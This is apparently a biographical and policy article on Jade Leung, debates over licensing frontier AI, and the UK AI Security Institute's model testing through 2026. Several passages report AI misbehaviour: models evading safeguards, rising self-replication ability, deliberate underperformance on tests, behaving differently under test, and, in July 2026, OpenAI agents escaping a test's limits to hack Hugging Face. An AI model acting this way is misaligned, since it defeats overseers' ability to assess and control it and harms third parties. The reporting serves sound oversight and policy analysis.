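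Howard said that the paper failed to address this imbalance of power. But Anderljung and colleagues had listed centralised power, abuse by governments and capture by industry among the dangers of their proposal. They suggested helping smaller developers with the costs, acting against abuses of market dominance, and supporting wide access to low-risk AI. In January 2024, two of them conceded in an article with the same main title, *Frontier AI Regulation*, that the market might become more concentrated (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024). They again recommended subsidies and antitrust enforcement, and added that the rules would probably affect only a handful of companies, which would soon be spending hundreds of millions of dollars on each model anyway.

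This addresses competition better than it addresses power. Subsidies might produce a few more licensed developers, but everyone else would still get the restricted service. Howard's alternative also has a serious gap. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But he also expected people to steal models, and a rule about how models are used does little to restrain people who steal them.

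Much of the disagreement is about whether wide access to a dangerous ability helps defenders more than attackers. Howard thought it would, since most people mean well and could work on defences together. The authors considered the question open, and thought it prudent to hold back potentially dangerous models until developers could release them safely. Howard's view is more plausible for software flaws, which defenders can find and fix, than for biological weapons, where a single attacker might be enough.

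Others doubted that licensing would do much good. After a US Senate hearing in May 2023 where several speakers proposed it, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told The Verge, in *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, that licensing might become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that let companies avoid real liability. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, found that simply copying American drug approval would suit frontier AI badly in several ways. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, wanted the law to cover large developers as companies instead of particular models or uses. The 2023 paper had left room for something similar, noting that a government could license either the activity or the company.

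### What governments and companies adopted

By late 2026, testing for dangerous abilities had become common. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, describes such tests as central to understanding catastrophic risk and cites the framework of Shevlane and colleagues. Reporting rules had a more mixed history. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above the 10^26 threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, although LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the definition of an incident fits these models poorly.

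California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have created a state Board of Frontier Models, according to the Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025). In 2025 the state passed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and protects whistleblowers. In Washington, the bipartisan Great American AI Act was still a draft in June 2026, when Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework. Neither the European nor the Californian law requires a licence to develop or release a frontier model.

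## In the British government, 2023 to 2026

Leung left OpenAI in October 2023, three months after the paper on regulating frontier AI appeared, and took a large pay cut to work for the British government. She explained in a September 2024 TIME magazine profile, *Jade Leung*, that she wanted a public interest body that was "genuinely representing people" to decide how AI is governed, and said that by definition this had to happen outside the companies developing AI. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), she added that there "aren't really legitimate sources" of these decisions apart from governments. In 2018 she had accepted that states were legitimate but doubted their competence, and her new job was to help make the British government more competent.

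When she moved, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) was still a small taskforce that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had set up that spring. He turned it into AISI in November. AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, lists her appointment as chief technology officer among the events since February, so she may have joined in October and received the title later.

### What AISI tests, and on whose terms

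AISI's most important work depends on seeing models before companies release them. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised Sunak early access, but nobody had settled what access meant, according to TIME. Officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would have allowed a deeper examination. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and giving them to one government would lead others to ask for them too. Officials then realised that they could run their planned tests by typing questions to the models, and dropped the request.

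A company could still watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of AISI's tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in anything classified. They use harmless stand-ins instead. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that a tester can ask about a harmless virus, because a model that gives detailed advice on it can do the same for a dangerous one.

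Leung's job was to hire researchers and to design and oversee the tests. The main ones measure whether a model could help someone carry out a cyber, chemical or biological attack. A more speculative set measures whether a model could escape its designers' control. AISI also tests how well models carry out long series of actions on their own, how easily users can get round their safeguards, and whether models can manipulate people. The 2023 paper on model evaluation had called for much of this testing, and a government is now doing some of the work.

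AISI grew quickly. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported that it had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before release. The AI Security Institute now reports more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. By September 2024 AISI had completed two tests under the early-access agreements, one of them on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Leung told TIME at the time that AISI was "the best single place" to have a model tested across a range of serious risks. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch. In *Our 2025 year in review* (2025), Adam Beaumont, then AISI's director, put the total at more than 30 and described continued cooperation from developers.

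Some of the results are worrying. When AISI and its American counterpart tested a version of Claude together, they found that users could routinely get round its safeguards. The model was also better than any they had tested before at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, AISI said it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. Models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Some models could also deliberately do badly on a test when told to.

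When it published the findings, the UK government said that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in AISI's tests. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, a problem raised in the 2023 evaluation paper.

By 2026 the fastest changes were in hacking. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was speeding up. It also found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of leading companies' closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Early testing is therefore useful mainly as a warning. If AISI finds a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model, defenders may have only a few months before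 anyone can download a model with a similar ability, whatever the closed model's developer agrees to.

AISI does not certify that any model is safe. Irving said that the science of testing is too weak to rule out all the risks, and that some of the necessary experiments could be done only inside the companies. AISI often keeps its results private, citing security and intellectual property, and often does not say whether a company acted on them. Outsiders can therefore see that AISI does a lot of testing, but they have much less evidence that it has made models safer.

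In February 2025 the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute and said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech." Its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that security had been the focus from the start. Fortune (2025) pointed out that AISI had also worked on social questions, including bias in AI used by transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on them. Leung does not seem to have commented publicly on the change. AISI narrowed its work less than the new name suggests. It still studies how AI influences people's views and how society can withstand the spread of AI.

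### How far AISI answers her objections to states

AISI has done most to address Leung's 2018 complaint about expertise. It hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in May 2024 it released free testing software that companies and other governments use. But it still knew less than the companies. In January 2025 it lacked the staff, equipment and access to look for dangers in a leading model's weights, research that happened mostly inside the companies.

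AISI also addresses her complaint about speed, because it needs no new law to test a new model and can change its tests as models change. But it moves fast partly because it isn't a regulator. It cannot order a company to hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release.

Leung joined because she wanted a public body to make the decisions, but AISI mostly supplies information to the people who make them. *Our First Year*, a November 2024 post by Leung and Oliver Ilott, then AISI's director, described the tests more modestly, as giving governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when, and how to intervene." AISI was also working on thresholds, levels of AI ability that would indicate severe risk and could trigger stricter regulation.

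The regulation has been slow to arrive. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won, but by January 2025 it had put no such rules before Parliament. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, still asking whether voluntary commitments from companies were enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

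She was referring to the attack over which California later sued OpenAI. That July, the company's AI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. She asked what reporting rules covered such incidents and how confident the government was in companies' own testing. The incident shows a gap in AISI's arrangements, because an outside test before release does little to control what a model does earlier, during its developer's own tests. The 2023 evaluation paper had recommended checks at that stage too, but the government relies on voluntary access, so it can only ask for them.

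Reliance on goodwill may also affect how AISI behaves. Irving said AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime." The government also has an economic motive, because it wants AI companies to invest in Britain. In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies AI's effects on society, questioned AISI's effectiveness and its voluntary testing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Two years later, as calls for regulation grew, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose.

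A law could reduce this dependence by requiring companies to share information with the government. It would not solve the problem Leung put first in 2018, that AI crosses the borders where a state's authority mostly ends. Britain has little legal power over the leading companies, most of which are American. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company.

AISI has tried to work around this by cooperating with other countries. It ran tests with its American counterpart, formed a partnership with Canada's institute, announced an office in San Francisco and published an international scientific report on AI safety. These arrangements spread knowledge but don't bind anyone. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urged Britain to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek global limits to prevent people from losing control of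 AI, and warned that this would need the United States and China.

### Advising the prime minister

In August 2025 Leung took on a second, broader job. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) says she would help the country "unlock the benefits and prepare for the impacts of transformative AI," meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. She would also help the prime minister use AI for economic growth. The announcement does not directly mention the dangers of AI, though "impacts" may include them.

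She reported to both the prime minister, Keir Starmer, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and divided her time between Downing Street and AISI, where she was chief technology officer. Her access to the prime minister should have made it easier for AISI's test results to influence policy. But she was also overseeing tests of AI companies' models while advising on how Britain could profit from their industry. The two jobs could conflict if an unwelcome result threatened an investment, though there is no public sign that this happened.

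She said little in public as adviser, and her advice to ministers is private. Her clearest statement came with the Trends Report in December 2025. She called it the most robust public evidence yet from a government body of how quickly frontier AI was advancing, and said that AISI's job was to "cut through speculation with rigorous science." She said the findings showed AI's "extraordinary potential" and the importance of independent evaluation. These remarks are consistent with both parts of her brief but don't indicate which laws, if any, she wanted.

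When Leung left the post, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with securing an AI deal between Britain and Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government makes it easier to build data centres. Narayan did not describe her part in either, and ministers tend to be generous in farewell statements. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan had proposed the zones in January 2025, before she became adviser, so she probably helped carry out the policy rather than devise it. Still, the deal and the zones suggest that her work as adviser went well beyond safety.

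### The change of September 2026

By then Andy Burnham had succeeded Starmer, and in July 2026 his government had created an AI Taskforce to direct its whole AI strategy. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gives the taskforce's remit as transforming public services and increasing growth. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, became its chair. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) names Ilott, with whom Leung had worked at AISI, as the official in charge. The government had also moved responsibility for AISI from the science and technology department to a new office serving the prime minister and cabinet.

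On 23 September the Cabinet Office announced that Leung would step back from both her full-time roles at the end of the month "due to personal circumstances." She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce, alongside her part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford.

She therefore still advises the government on safety and security, while others have taken over the growth half of her old brief. Her new post may be important because the Taskforce's published remit is mainly about using AI more widely, and somebody has to raise the risks. It is hard to judge from the titles how much influence she will have part-time.

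The Cabinet Office said it would appoint a new adviser "in due course." A month later Burnham was still looking for one, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which cited The Guardian. The adviser would help prepare for AI's effects on employment, particularly on junior professional jobs and new graduates, and advise on frontier AI and on its use in public services. The government does not appear to have named anyone by early December 2026.

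### How others read her appointments

Matt Clifford, whom she replaced as adviser, called her selection "a superb appointment" and joked that she was a major upgrade on the last adviser. Clifford, an investor, had helped organise the 2023 AI Safety Summit and led the Action Plan. He praised her experience in AI companies, venture capital and government, and expected her to make Britain "an AI winner," as quoted in UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to the prime minister*. His praise, like the official announcement, was mostly about winning and included nothing about safety.

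Like UKTN, Tech.eu put OpenAI in its headline, *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), as did Markson (2025) in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. By then Leung had worked for the government for nearly two years, about as long as she had spent at OpenAI. The headlines named the more famous employer, but the articles contained no objections to her appointment.

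No prominent critic seems to have attacked either of her government appointments by name. The closest criticism came in the month she moved, when The Citizens (2023), a British campaigning journalism group, published an investigation of AISI's predecessor. It argued that the taskforce was "riddled with conflicts of interest" and contained several effective altruists. It claimed that the government was focusing on distant catastrophes at the expense of present harms, such as biased algorithms and disinformation, because of the influence of large technology companies and effective altruism.

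The Citizens named Clifford and three AI researchers, Paul Christiano, Yoshua Bengio and David Krueger. Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021, Bengio's research centre had received money from Google, and Krueger had received grants from effective altruist funders. The Citizens did not name Leung, but the argument could easily apply to her too, since she had just left OpenAI and had spoken at effective altruism conferences.

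The government department responsible for the taskforce did not answer the journalists' questions, according to Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). The taskforce's progress report had said that all appointments would follow the department's rules on conflicts of interest, but the department did not explain what this meant in practice, which was a poor response to a reasonable question. But the investigation documents connections without showing that they changed any decision. Company influence may lead people to worry about catastrophic risk, or they may work on AI, join effective altruism and enter government because they already worry about it.

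The worry about company ties has some force in Leung's case, because AISI tested OpenAI's o1 model while she was AISI's chief technology officer. But a government that wants staff who understand frontier models has to recruit many of them from the few companies that build such models. Excluding those recruits would bring back the lack of expertise that Leung complained of in 2018. Publishing test results and setting clear rules on who may test whose models would be a better safeguard, but AISI has published fairly little of what it found.

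Clifford later faced much sharper criticism for moving the other way. In 2026 he accepted a job at Anthropic but planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (Aria), which invests public money in research, much of it related to AI. In her September letter, Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. He resigned from Aria three days later, saying he did not want his new role to distract from the agency's work, as Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported. Onwurah said questions remained.

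Onwurah objected to people holding a public post and a company job at the same time. Leung quit OpenAI when she entered government, and the outside position she took in 2026 is at a university research centre.
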